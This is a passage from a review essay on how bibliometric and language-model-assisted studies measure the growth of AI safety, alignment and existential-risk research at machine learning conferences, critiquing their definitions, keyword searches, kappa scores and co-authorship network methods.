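The other team used a closely related DeepSeek model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at the three main venues from 2019 to 2026. It also used four categories and a narrow definition of safety. The team scored each safety paper on a seven-point scale for how central safety was to the paper, rather than removing marginal papers in a second pass, and published the model's reasoning so that anyone could dispute a label.

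| Year | Safety papers, three main venues | Share | Safety papers, Silva's ten venues | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | – | – |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021–2022 | 79 | 0.8% | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 1,282 | 6.4% |
| 2026 (no NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% | – | – |

The 2026 figures cover only ICLR and ICML, because NeurIPS meets at the end of the year. The share of safety papers is similar at all three conferences, so the partial figures are probably representative of the full year. ICLR and ICML had already accepted more safety papers in 2026 than all three conferences did in 2025.

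The two series match closely, but this is weaker evidence of their accuracy than a match between independent counts would be. Both teams used DeepSeek models and nearly identical categories, and the three main venues supply 59% of Silva's corpus. If DeepSeek's models misclassify a certain kind of abstract, both counts will contain the same error.

Even so, misclassification could not plausibly explain the rise. If the model wrongly accepted one in 500 unrelated papers, it would add about five false matches in 2019 and 22 in 2026, when there were 999 matches in total. The size of the increase is less certain than its direction. The three-venue team's figure of 25-fold growth in share depends on nine papers in 2019. Chance could easily have made that six or twelve, which would have changed the growth to about 38-fold or 19-fold.

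The thirteenfold growth that Silva reports in safety's share of papers depends heavily on the weakest label, which separates papers about safety from those that mention it as a side note (kappa 0.46). Before the second pass removed the side-note papers, safety's share was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher in every year. Silva takes this steady gap as evidence that the lenient first pass did not create the trend. This is right about the trend's direction, but adding the same amount to a small share and a large one shrinks the ratio between them. With the side-note papers included, the share rises from roughly 2% to roughly 8%, or about fourfold. The gain in percentage points is similar in both versions.

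Both teams find the sharpest rise between 2023 and 2024, when safety's share nearly tripled. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and research takes months to do and months more to review, so a strong response to it would show up around then. Silva also links the jump to accounts that date the institutional rise of AI safety to 2023.

The definitions probably also contributed to the jump. A researcher who attacked image classifiers in 2020 and chatbots in 2024 would have moved from reliability to safety under Silva's rules, perhaps without becoming more worried about catastrophe. Many researchers must have made a similar switch as language models came to dominate the field. Neither count distinguishes them from researchers who took up safety because they had become concerned.

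Silva also finds that safety overtook ethics in 2025, with 1,282 papers to 1,213. Ethics had grown too, from 318 papers in 2020, and its share stayed between 5% and 7% throughout. The 69-paper margin is small given the uncertainty about which papers should count. The result is much firmer at the machine learning and language-processing conferences, where safety led by 1,255 papers to 836. Ethics has its own conferences, where safety papers rarely appear.

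### What the safety papers are about

Interpretability (761 papers), red-teaming (422) and alignment training (398) make up 72% of Silva's safety papers. Work on understanding models fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while work on attacking, defending, constraining and testing them rose from 18% to 60%.

Agent foundations had the sharpest fall, from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 (six of 34) to 0.6% in 2025 (about eight of 1,282). The number of these papers rose slightly. Their share of all accepted papers roughly halved, from about 0.09% to 0.04%, but with so few papers, chance could produce a drop of that size. Agent foundations became a tiny part of safety research because the conferences accepted so many more safety papers on other topics.

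The two counts differ on which safety topic was largest in 2020. In the three-venue count, adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to fool a model) was the largest from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability passed it in 2023. In Silva's count, interpretability and related work led in 2020, with more than half of all safety papers. Silva's rules class most attacks on image classifiers as reliability but count interpretability research on even the smallest models as safety, which would favour this result. More robustness work seems to have been accepted under the three-venue prompt, since the topic makes up 13% of that count's safety papers and 6% of Silva's. The counts include only 26 and 34 safety papers for 2020, so a handful of borderline decisions could also have changed the order.

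Silva found that 37% of safety abstracts describe no harm. The abstracts that do describe harm typically use the words "harmful", "attacks", "outputs" and "jailbreak", which refer to a model's behaviour rather than its victims. Only 11% of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. The 11% figure is weak evidence about catastrophe, because the instructions excluded catastrophic risk on its own. The 37% figure is more informative, because these papers met a definition written around misalignment, misuse and catastrophe, yet their abstracts gave no danger as a reason for the work.

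Both counts also sort papers by topic. Four of the topics are especially relevant to catastrophic risk: AI control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations, and biorisk. Research on scheming examines whether models deceive people to pursue hidden aims. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could, for example, help someone carry out a serious attack. Biorisk concerns biological threats.

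| Topic | Three main venues, 2019–2026 | Silva's ten venues, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 9 | 2 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 14 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 11 |
| Biorisk | 3 | 1 |
| All four | 101 | 28 |
| All safety papers | 2,328 | 2,182 |
| Four topics as a share of safety | 4.3% | 1.3% |

The three-venue count is larger partly because it includes 2026, which supplied 43% of its safety papers. Several of these topics had barely existed a few years earlier. The different venues can't explain the larger number, because Silva's corpus includes all three.

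But Silva found only 28 such papers at ten venues up to 2025. If the two classifications agreed on the papers they both cover, at least 73 of the 101 would have to come from 2019 or 2026, and almost all of those from 2026, since 2019 had only nine safety papers. The four topics would then make up about 7% of safety papers in 2026 and no more than about 2% in the years before. A jump like that is possible, but different prompts probably explain part of the difference between the two counts.

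The difference between the lists of topics would have this effect. Silva's prompt has a heading for audits and another for evaluations of harm and trustworthiness, which received 91 papers. The three-venue list has neither, so a paper that tests a chatbot for harmful behaviour may well have been classified under dangerous capabilities. The two counts differ most on that topic, with 55 papers against 11.

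These topics account for about one in 550 accepted papers in the three-venue count and one in 2,500 in Silva's. Because each paper gets one main topic, the figures leave out an interpretability paper whose authors hope to catch a scheming model, even if they explain this in the abstract. The figures describe what researchers studied, so they give only a rough idea of how many wrote about catastrophe or had it in mind.

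The three-venue team wanted to score each paper for its relevance to existential risk, which would have addressed the question more directly. It decided against this because language models judged relevance poorly and human judgements sometimes contradicted each other.

### Fewer ties to safety organisations

The same team also searched the first page and acknowledgements of each safety paper for names from a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. It used a language model to check whether each match was a real connection or a passing mention. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a real connection. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers whose full text the team could obtain had one, or 16%.

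Nine papers make a poor baseline, but the fall doesn't depend on them. Over the whole period, about 600 of some 2,300 papers had a connection. Excluding 2026, the count was about 450 of 1,350, or a third. If the team counted connections the same way throughout, the proportion in 2026 was about half that of the earlier years combined. The number of papers with a connection still grew thirtyfold from 2019 to 2026, while the number without one grew two-hundredfold, from four to 804.

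Some of the decline could come from the list, because missing newer organisations would make recent papers look less connected. The team estimates that its search missed about a tenth of affiliations, too few to change the overall result. A tie to a listed organisation is also only weak evidence of concern about catastrophe. Google DeepMind appears on 107 of the papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51, and these companies have commercial reasons to want well-behaved models. Funding is stronger evidence. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has long supported work on catastrophic risks from AI, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, while the next most common philanthropic funder appears in ten.

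Most of the growth therefore came from researchers with no visible link to the organisations that built the field, and their arrival alone could change the typical safety abstract.

### Why one share is flat and the other steep

Stanford HAI's count of responsible-AI papers seems to contradict all of this, because their share at the general conferences has stayed near 8% since 2019. The trends differ mainly because Stanford HAI's count started much higher. Its broad keywords already matched established work on privacy, fairness and adversarial attacks in 2019. Its security and safety category alone had 162 papers that year at six conferences, while nine papers at three of those conferences met the narrow definition.

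The three main venues accepted 4.5 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019, and the number of responsible AI papers grew at about the same rate. A category that starts with nine papers can grow much faster than the conferences and still make up less than a tenth of the programme.

The starting points can't be the whole explanation, though. If Stanford HAI's count had included every frontier-safety paper, their gain of nearly six percentage points would have raised the 8% well above its old level unless the older topics had declined sharply. Instead, Stanford HAI's labels for privacy, fairness and transparency together grew about sixfold over the same years. Its keywords must therefore have missed many of the papers that the language models classified as safety.

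The 2025 figures reflect the missing papers. The narrow count found 744 safety papers at three conferences, while Stanford HAI listed only 641 under security and safety at six. Stanford HAI puts interpretability under transparency, and its keywords don't include "alignment", so it counts a paper on training a model to follow human preferences only if the paper matches another term. Alignment training was one of the largest topics in both narrow counts.

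Researchers can agree quite well about which papers concern ethics but draw the limits of safety very differently, as Silva's comparison with the labels of Roytburg and Miller shows. Roytburg and Miller used a broader definition of safety. Silva's first pass put 81% of the papers they had labelled ethics in the same class. Of the 1,882 papers they had labelled safety, it put only 27% under safety, 31% under reliability and 32% under general machine learning.

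Stanford HAI's series better measures how much of a conference is about responsible AI in the widest sense, which is about the same as in 2019. The narrow counts better measure how much is about the behaviour and misuse of highly capable systems, which has grown from almost nothing to between 6% and 8%. Neither measures how often authors mention catastrophe.

Silva's labels would allow a more direct test, because they cover robustness and frontier safety in the same corpus. Adding the reliability class to the safety class would produce a broad category with consistent rules. If the combined share had stayed level since 2020 while safety's share rose, much of that rise would probably reflect a shift from older kinds of reliability research to work on language models. If the combined share had risen as much as safety's, safety research would have grown without reducing reliability's share of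 papers.

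## Close reading of how papers use "safety", "existential risk" and "alignment"

Someone has to read a paper to learn what its authors mean by "safety" and whether they believe in a danger they mention, because the paper's category doesn't show either. The studies that do this cover hundreds of papers at most, and nearly all still begin with a keyword search.

### What safety papers are about

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh studied which risks peer-reviewed safety research addresses. In November 2023 they searched Scopus and Web of Science for AI papers with a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords. Each paper also had to contain a word linked to a stage of a system's life, from design to deletion. The list of accepted words included "model", "system" and "data", so this requirement can't have excluded much. The search returned 2,666 papers, and they found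 another 117 by following citations from 11 influential ones.

They then dropped papers that weren't mainly about AI, applied only to one narrow domain, or didn't give a clear need for safe AI as part of their motivation. This left 383 papers, about one in seven.

The most common of the eight types of risk they found was noise and outliers, which covers models that fail on corrupted or mislabelled data. Lack of monitoring came next, followed by misspecified systems, lack of control, unsafe exploration by learning agents, adversarial attacks, and data that change over time. The rarest was undesirable behaviour, which includes the few papers that discuss existential risk directly, along with mathematical work on agents that rewrite their own code or tamper with their own rewards.

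They also mapped which terms occur together in titles and abstracts, and found four clusters, none of them devoted to existential risk. The largest covered human and social concerns such as trust and accountability. The other three covered safe reinforcement learning (training agents by trial and error within limits), supervised learning that copes with noise, and adversarial attacks and defences.

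Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues the safety engineering of fields like aviation, and that existential risk should not define it. They think defining it that way would exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public, and turn people who doubt the extinction forecasts against safety measures in general. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, made the same case to a wider audience. Neither piece dismisses existential risk, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh call for more research on it.

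The search used broad safety terms, so it found broad safety work. "Robust", for example, is a standard word in statistics for methods that tolerate noise and outliers, and noise and outliers were the largest category. A search for "superintelligence" and "loss of control" would have produced a very different ranking. The term map has a similar problem. It shows only terms that occur in at least ten papers, so "extinction" would be missing even if nine of the 383 abstracts had mentioned it.

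The reading stage partly addresses this objection, since every paper kept after it gave safety as a motive. But reading can't recover papers that the search missed. The review is good evidence that a large body of safety research has nothing to do with extinction, but poor evidence of that body's share of all safety research, because the measured share depends on the search terms. The sample also ends before frontier safety's share of conference papers nearly tripled in 2024. The recommendation about how to define the field rests mostly on how a narrow definition would affect people's willingness to take part, which can't be determined by counting papers.

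Among the papers read, earlier ones on training safer agents mostly gave technical reasons for the work, such as the difficulties of reinforcement learning. More recent ones explicitly aim to match a machine's rewards to human goals, and call this value alignment. Some of the rise in "alignment" could therefore come from researchers giving a new reason for a familiar kind of work, which a count would miss.

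Papers that agree safety is important may still define it differently. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes that some AI researchers use "safety" to mean preventing accidents and others use it to mean steering systems towards human values. Engineers of safety-critical systems distinguish safety from whether a system does what its designers intended. A car that accelerates exactly as its driver asks is working as intended but can still kill someone. "Ethics" also covers different topics at different conferences. In Silva's data, almost half of the ethics papers at NeurIPS and ICML concern privacy, while those at FAccT and AIES are spread across governance, participation and accountability.

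### What existential-risk papers argue

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) used much narrower search terms. In September 2024 they searched the same two databases for papers that combined AI with "existential risk", "catastrophic risk" or "human extinction", or that used phrases such as "rogue AI". They found 188 distinct papers. They kept 110 after reading the abstracts and 81 after reading the full papers. Even with these specific terms, more than half of the matches failed the criteria, for example because they mentioned existential risk only briefly.

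The papers they discuss appeared in philosophy journals such as *Synthese* and *Inquiry*, in *AI & Society*, and in edited books. A few appeared in computer science journals, including the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, which published an argument from computability theory that a superintelligence cannot be contained. None of these examples comes from NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. The review is therefore mainly a guide to a debate that takes place alongside machine learning, and it provides little evidence of how often researchers raise the subject in their conference papers.

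Bareis and colleagues describe the authors as mostly computer scientists and engineers, and complain that the humanities and social sciences are largely missing. That seems inconsistent with the philosophy journals and with the number of their own examples written by philosophers.

Their main criticism is that the papers assume what they ought to show. Many move from today's AI to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match people at most mental tasks, without explaining how one would lead to the other. Many also treat consciousness or self-awareness as the turning point. One paper predicts that machines will develop motives once they become aware of their own mortality.

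Bareis and colleagues also distrust numerical forecasts, such as one paper's estimate of a 5% chance that AGI will arrive within the next few years, and other papers' predicted dates for human-level AI. They argue that such figures make speculation look objective and its authors look like experts. Finally, they complain that almost none of the papers discuss the chips, money, infrastructure and politics on which AI depends. They conclude that policymakers should not give priority to the futures these papers describe.

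A defender of the literature could answer most of these criticisms. The argument that a system might pursue a badly chosen goal assumes that the system is competent, but not that it is conscious. One definition that Bareis and colleagues quote likewise requires only that a system surpass people in areas such as planning, persuasion and hacking. Anyone who decides how much attention a risk deserves relies on some estimate of its likelihood, as the review does when it judges these futures implausible, and stating a figure such as 5% makes the estimate easier to challenge.

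The complaint about missing chips and money is a serious one against a forecast with a date, such as one paper's claim that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. It matters less to a conditional argument about what would happen if such systems existed. The review also reports most of its findings in words like "many" and "a considerable proportion", so it is hard to tell whether the weakest arguments are typical of the 81 papers.

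The corpus contains both papers that worry about existential risk and papers that criticize that worry, which may be the most important result for anyone counting words. One paper calls longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh very heavily in present decisions, "absurd". Another disputes the idea that machine intelligence could keep growing at an accelerating rate. A third suggests that the corporate market economy already behaves like an uncontrolled superintelligence. All of these match a search for existential risk, as would the review by Bareis and colleagues. A rising count of the phrase could therefore come from growing worry or from growing irritation with people who worry.

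### How a keyword search for "alignment" goes wrong

Dönmez and Falenska published enough detail about how they filtered their archive of language-processing papers to show where false matches come from.

| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| All entries from 2022 to August 2025 | 37,260 |
| Entries with an English abstract | 34,135 |
| At least two keyword matches | 1,089 |
| Unrelated topic groups removed | 790 |
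| Alignment focus, in a reader's judgement | 497 |
| Social as well as technical aspects | 291 |
| Text only | 281 |

They report in their main text that they searched 37,260 abstracts, but their appendix shows that this was the number of entries before they removed those without an English abstract.

The stem "align" alone matched 3,344 abstracts, about one in ten. Dönmez and Falenska excluded most of these by requiring a second keyword, such as "feedback" or "preferences", a threshold they chose after checking a sample of 100 papers. The rule also removes any relevant abstract that uses only one of the listed words.

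They then used a program to group the 1,089 papers by vocabulary into 20 topics, and discarded ten of the topics. The largest discarded topic, with 69 papers, covered systems that combine images and text, where "alignment" often means matching a picture to its description. They also discarded machine translation, summarisation and recommender systems. This method saves a lot of reading, but it can exclude relevant papers. A paper on how a medical chatbot should refuse dangerous requests could easily have been discarded with the other medical papers.

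The readers, three graduate students in computational linguistics, rejected 293 (37%) of the remaining 790 papers, which left 497. At first they didn't agree very well on whether a paper was about alignment, with an average kappa of 0.55 on an initial batch of 50 papers. After they discussed their disagreements, it rose to 0.80 on the next 50, and each of them then labelled a share of the rest alone. The final count therefore depends partly on an understanding these three people reached with each other, and another three might have reached a somewhat different one.

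### Aligned to what?

Dönmez and Falenska closely analysed 281 abstracts, and 69 of them, about a quarter, don't make clear how the system is supposed to behave. This was the most common label, ahead of safety, which applied to 62. Other abstracts described systems meant to be factual, unbiased, sensitive to culture, suited to a particular user or, in one case, funny. No label was specifically for loss of control, deception or catastrophe, although some of the papers labelled as safety may be about them. The readers labelled only titles and abstracts, so the full text of some of the 69 papers probably does state the intended behaviour.

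A paper may say that a chatbot should be polite without saying whose idea of politeness it should follow, or why. Dönmez and Falenska find that papers often leave out the standard behind a behaviour, or confuse the two, but they don't count how often.

For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 influential papers on value alignment. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for values, and 91% didn't identify a particular group whose values the system should follow. One exception was an OpenAI paper whose authors acknowledged that they had aligned their model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labellers and researchers.

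These percentages are less precise than they look. The readers agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defines value, but their average kappa was only 0.22. Kappa was 0.30 on whether a paper says whose values it means. The sampling also favoured the result about preferences, because Smart and colleagues drew their sample from papers that cited at least one of four well-known works, three of which are about learning from human preferences or feedback. The general finding is better supported than the figures, because *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) reviewed 172 papers and also found that definitions were often shallow, when papers gave them at all.

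Abstracts are short, and many researchers use "alignment" simply as the name of a training stage, so a missing definition doesn't prove that the authors were confused or didn't care about catastrophe. Smart and colleagues also found some papers that present alignment as essential for averting catastrophic and existential risks.

A count of the word "alignment" combines uses that mean different things. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) collects definitions that differ over whose aims matter. Some say AI should follow its designers' goals, and others say developers should be able to tune it to their users' norms. Others concern whether an AI system's own goals match those of humans. Only this last kind of definition is close to the old worry about machines that pursue their own ends.

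### When a word changes its meaning

The mixture of meanings of "alignment" has almost certainly changed from year to year, if only because papers on learning from human feedback have multiplied quickly. A count of the word therefore probably doesn't show the trend in each meaning.

*"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, a blog post, describes a change in how researchers use the two terms. Its author wrote in a 2021 doctoral thesis that "AI alignment" was overtaking "AI safety" as the name for technical work on existential risk, and was the more specific term. More recently, another researcher told the author, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". The author thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier. This is a single anecdote, but it suggests that some researchers no longer associate "alignment" with extinction.

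*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) uses lists of search phrases to sort alignment papers into four kinds. The first kind covers general training methods, such as learning from human feedback. The other three cover trade-offs between objectives, disagreement about whose values count, and ways for a system to resolve ambiguity with its user. The four kinds were fairly balanced in 2022, when trade-offs made up about 33% of the papers, but general methods quickly came to dominate.

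Part of that shift comes from the search itself. The general list includes "direct preference optimization", a method introduced in 2023, so the list was bound to match more papers after that. Every search also required the phrase "large language model" or its abbreviation, which leaves out most of the older work on alignment. The study therefore can't show whether the newer meaning displaced the original one.

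A more direct method is to compare the words that surround "alignment" in different years. A program processes all the abstracts from one year and gives each word a vector, a list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. If the words with vectors closest to that of "alignment" were "intentions" and "superintelligence" in 2017 and "preferences" and "fine-tuning" in 2025, its use would have changed, regardless of how often it appeared.

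Vectors from two separate years can't usually be compared directly, because each run of the program may orient its axes differently. *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change* (2016) solves this by rotating one year's vectors to fit the next year's as closely as possible. If *W*ₜ is the table of all word vectors in year *t*, the method finds the rotation *Q* that minimises

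‖*QW*ₜ − *W*ₜ₊₁‖.

After the rotation, most words should lie close to their old positions, and a word that has moved far has probably changed in use. This step is usually called "aligning" the vectors, so a keyword search for "alignment" would count papers that use this step. *SciEvo* (2024) applied a related method to the titles of two million papers and traced how "artificial intelligence" moved towards the vocabulary of large language models.

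Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for "alignment" across machine learning papers. The closest study, *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026), is about one company, OpenAI. It tracked how often certain words occurred, and in which phrases, in 424 articles from OpenAI's website and 180 of its publications.

Their clearest example is "policy". The website articles used it 143 times in 2017, 10 times in 2020 and 122 times in 2024. In 2017 the word mostly appeared in phrases like "policy gradient", where a policy is the rule by which a learning agent chooses its actions. By 2024 it was appearing in phrases like "usage policy", so the two peaks are almost unrelated and don't show that the company lost and then regained an interest.

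The phrases containing "safety" changed more gradually, from "safety gym", a set of test environments for learning agents, to "safety incident" and later "safety security committee". Mentions of "safe" and "safety" grew from 64 in 2022 to 687 in 2024. "Alignment" rose from 4 mentions in 2021 to 57 in 2022, then fell to 40 in 2024. Wilfley and colleagues didn't adjust these counts for how much the company published each year, so the growth is partly due to the company publishing more text. The fall in "alignment" is more interesting because it happened despite that increase, although a single company's website is weak evidence about a whole field.

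A similar study of conference abstracts would have only one vector per word per year, which averages all the word's senses. The vector for "alignment" could therefore move a long way because papers on preference training outnumbered all others, even if no author had started to use the word differently. Giving each sense its own vector would help.

The other difficulty is that some authors may mean two things at once. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, whose abstract appears in Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026), argue that terms like "alignment" often combine a narrow technical definition with a broader everyday meaning, and they call this strategic polysemy. An author might use "alignment" for a training method while letting readers think of human values in general. Comparing the surrounding words could not separate the two meanings, because those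 words would be the same in either case.

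## Citation and co-authorship networks

Unlike a word count, studies of citation and co-authorship networks can help show whether the papers that use a catastrophic-risk term come from many unconnected teams or from one circle of colleagues. If the term passes from one group to others, the field is taking it up. If it stays with the group that started it, its share of papers may shrink simply because everyone else is publishing more.

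In a *co-authorship network*, each point is a researcher, and a link joins any two who have written a paper together. A *citation cluster* is a set of papers that cite each other, or the same earlier works, much more than they cite anything else. *Homophily* is the share of links that join members of the same group. With two groups of equal size, homophily would be about 50% if researchers chose co-authors without regard to group, and 100% if the groups never worked together.

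### Two camps of authors

Roytburg and Miller used a co-authorship network to measure how separately safety and ethics researchers work. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. In a trial on 225 hand-labelled papers, the search caught 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but its false-positive rates were 41% and 56%. They therefore had a language model check the nearly 12,000 matches, and it kept 6,442.

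To test the model, they compared 120 of its decisions with those of two human readers, who agreed with it on 109 and 113. They also report a kappa of 0.925 between the two readers, but this seems to be a plain rate of agreement with no correction for chance, since the readers agreed on 111 of the 120 papers (92.5%).

They then scored each paper by dividing its number of safety keywords by its total number of safety and ethics keywords. They classed the 2,874 papers that scored 1 as pure safety, the 2,959 that scored 0 as pure ethics, and the other 609 as mixed. They scored authors the same way, based on all their papers. The author network includes only the 4,564 authors (22%) with at least two papers in the set.

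In this network, 83.1% of collaborations were between members of the same camp. Roytburg and Miller compared this with networks in which they shuffled the camp labels or rewired the links at random, and fewer than one in a hundred of those had a share as high.

Their other main result is that very few people connect the camps. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. (In the abstract, 5% of *papers* account for more than 85% of the bridging links, but the figures in the underlying table are for authors.) Roytburg and Miller conclude that exchange between the fields depends on a few people.

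The shuffled networks give little support to that conclusion. When the camp labels were random, the top 5% still carried 86.4% of the chains. A few prolific people sit at the centre of this network, so chains between any two groups tend to run through them.

Co-authorship distances between researchers are also less clear-cut than the homophily figure. The table shows how many pairs of researchers are connected by a chain of co-authors within a given number of steps.

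| Steps | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Chains of five steps or fewer connect a smaller share of mixed pairs (one safety researcher and one ethics researcher) than the 21.5% that Roytburg and Miller found with shuffled labels. But an ethics researcher is more likely to be within five steps of a given safety researcher than of another ethics researcher, so ethics researchers are evidently not closely connected to one another. At seven steps, the share of mixed pairs connected differs from the average for same-camp pairs by one percentage point, which is not statistically significant.

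### How the keywords shaped the camps

Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between authors who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. That can't be right, because 51% of the authors in the network are mixed. Their figures for each camp show what they probably did. Of the links that involve safety researchers, 73.5% stay within safety, and the figure for ethics is 68.2%. If *S* is the number of links within safety, *E* the number within ethics and *X* the number between them, then

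*S*/(*S* + *X*) = 0.735 and *E*/(*E* + *X*) = 0.682,

which makes *S* about 2.77*X* and *E* about 2.14*X*. The overall homophily is then

(*S* + *E*)/(*S* + *E* + *X*) = 4.91/5.91 = 83.1%,

exactly the published figure. The calculation must therefore have used two camps and no mixed group. It can't simply have left the mixed authors out, since a pure safety author and a pure ethics author could never have written a paper together. That paper would have to contain only safety keywords and only ethics keywords. Presumably each mixed author went into whichever camp was nearer.

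Co-authors share at least one paper, which counts towards both of their scores. Suppose two researchers have three papers each, one of them joint, and a coin toss decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics. If each researcher is placed in the camp that matches most of their papers, they will land in the same camp 62.5% of the time rather than 50%. If two of the three papers are joint, they will match 75% of the time. Some of the gap between 50% and 83.1% therefore comes from how the study assigned authors to camps.

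Co-authors automatically resemble each other because their labels are based partly on the same papers. Shuffling the authors' labels doesn't reveal this problem, because it removes that resemblance along with any real preference for co-authors in the same camp. A fairer test would shuffle the scores among the papers and then reassign each author to a camp. The true separation might still be large, since ethics has its own conferences and draws on different disciplines, but the published tests can't show how large.

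The communities are also defined by the keywords their papers use. "Interpretability" is a safety keyword and "transparency" an ethics keyword, so two teams with similar methods can be placed in different communities because they prefer different words. Co-authors of a paper necessarily share its wording. The network therefore can't provide independent evidence that separate communities use separate vocabularies.

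Membership in the safety or ethics camp doesn't show whether a researcher fears catastrophe. Only nine safety keywords are listed under catastrophic and existential outcomes, and the list also includes "testing", "validation" and "human feedback". Under Silva's narrower definition, only about a quarter of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled safety qualified. Roytburg and Miller suggest that the camps stay apart partly because some ethics researchers see talk of extinction as a distraction from present harms. That may be true, but separate departments and conferences would produce the same pattern without any disagreement about extinction.

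A better design would define the groups without using their words, for example by department, by funder or from the links alone, and then compare their vocabularies. It would also need a separate network for each period, because a network that pools six years can't show a term spreading from one group to another. Roytburg and Miller have published their code and filtered data, which such a study could use as a starting point.

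*What holds AI safety together*, a LessWrong post by social science doctoral students, maps co-authorship across 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025. The students chose the papers by hand, using reading lists and landmark works rather than keywords. More than 95% of the 1,815 authors belong to a single connected network. The large AI companies publish the most papers but collaborate relatively little with outsiders, and the researchers who link different parts of the network have often worked in both universities and industry.

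The students tried to collect the papers that practitioners regard as canonical, so they were likely to find a connected community. Commenters on the post objected that 200 papers was too few and that research fellowship programmes alone would supply hundreds more. Readers can also learn little from the sample about the newcomers who now write most safety papers at the main venues and have no visible tie to a safety organisation.

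### The literature that names catastrophe

In July 2024, Jehn and colleagues searched OpenAlex for "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" and found 3,437 documents that mention either term. They grouped these by *bibliographic coupling*, which treats two documents as similar when their reference lists overlap. A shared reference counts for less if many other documents also cite it, so citing the same famous book does little to make two documents similar.

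After removing irrelevant groups, Jehn and colleagues had 1,105 documents in ten clusters. The literature grew about fifteenfold, from around ten documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. Computer science papers on arXiv grew about twelvefold over the same years, so the growth is less exceptional than it sounds. Output dipped in 2020, when the pandemic cluster grew and the others shrank or stayed the same size. Jehn and colleagues think researchers may have switched to studying COVID-19, and a fall in risk papers can come from such a change of subject.

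AI is the largest topic, with about a quarter of each year's publications. That would be roughly 40 documents in 2023, when the three main machine learning venues accepted thousands of papers. The references in the AI cluster overlap most with those in a cluster of foundational texts, such as Bostrom's definition of existential risk. Jehn and colleagues attribute this overlap to the early scholars' particular interest in advanced AI.

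The clusters show which documents draw on the same sources, but not which ones agree. Most documents in the AI cluster examine dangers, but some argue that the dangers are overstated, and others discuss the moral status of digital minds. An author who rejects Bostrom's argument has to cite it, so the paper ends up in the same cluster as papers by people who accept it.

The network excludes about half of the original documents because they share too few references with the rest or because OpenAlex lacks their reference lists. It omits Joseph Carlsmith's 2022 report on whether AI poses an existential risk, even though that question is central to the field. A document's absence from a cluster is therefore weak evidence that its author worked in isolation.

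Jehn and colleagues did not measure whether machine learning papers cite this literature. Their set contains only documents that use one of the two phrases, so a conference paper that cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* without using either could be missing. They describe their climate cluster as mostly the work of catastrophe researchers, with much less from climate researchers. The AI cluster may have the same bias, especially since much technical work on advanced AI appears on forums that OpenAlex doesn't cover.

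### Where the technical papers sat

Toner and Acharya (2022) give some indirect evidence in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*. They used a map of science that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had built by grouping papers according to their citations. They found 42 clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained a safety keyword and at least half were about AI. After reading titles and abstracts, they kept eight clusters with 15,197 papers in total, less than 1% of the papers in all the AI clusters on the map.

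Three of the eight clusters covered robustness, two covered interpretability, and three covered reward learning, in which a system infers its goal from people. The robustness clusters had almost no papers before 2014 and grew quickly from about 2017. Their two most-cited papers, from 2014 and 2015, introduced adversarial examples. One showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make a program label a school bus as an ostrich. The most-cited works on reward learning were older: a 2009 survey of robots that learn from demonstrations, and two early papers on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a goal from observed behaviour. Toner and Acharya thought that much of the work in those clusters was done for reasons other than safety.

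The broader discussion of AI risk formed a ninth cluster of 1,268 papers, which appears in an appendix because it wasn't mainly technical. Its most-cited work was Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, a popular book that predicts machines will surpass human intelligence within decades. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* were also near the top. Citations tied *Concrete Problems* more closely to books about the future of intelligence than to the technical research it was meant to encourage.

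The technical work that grew in the late 2010s therefore seems to have had its own starting points and standard references. If so, robustness papers multiplied but drew little on the literature on catastrophe. This evidence is only suggestive, because the map places each paper in a single cluster and doesn't show its weaker links to others. The clusters also predate the spread of chatbots, and they no longer exist in that form because CSET redrew the map in August 2021.

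### What companies publish and who cites it

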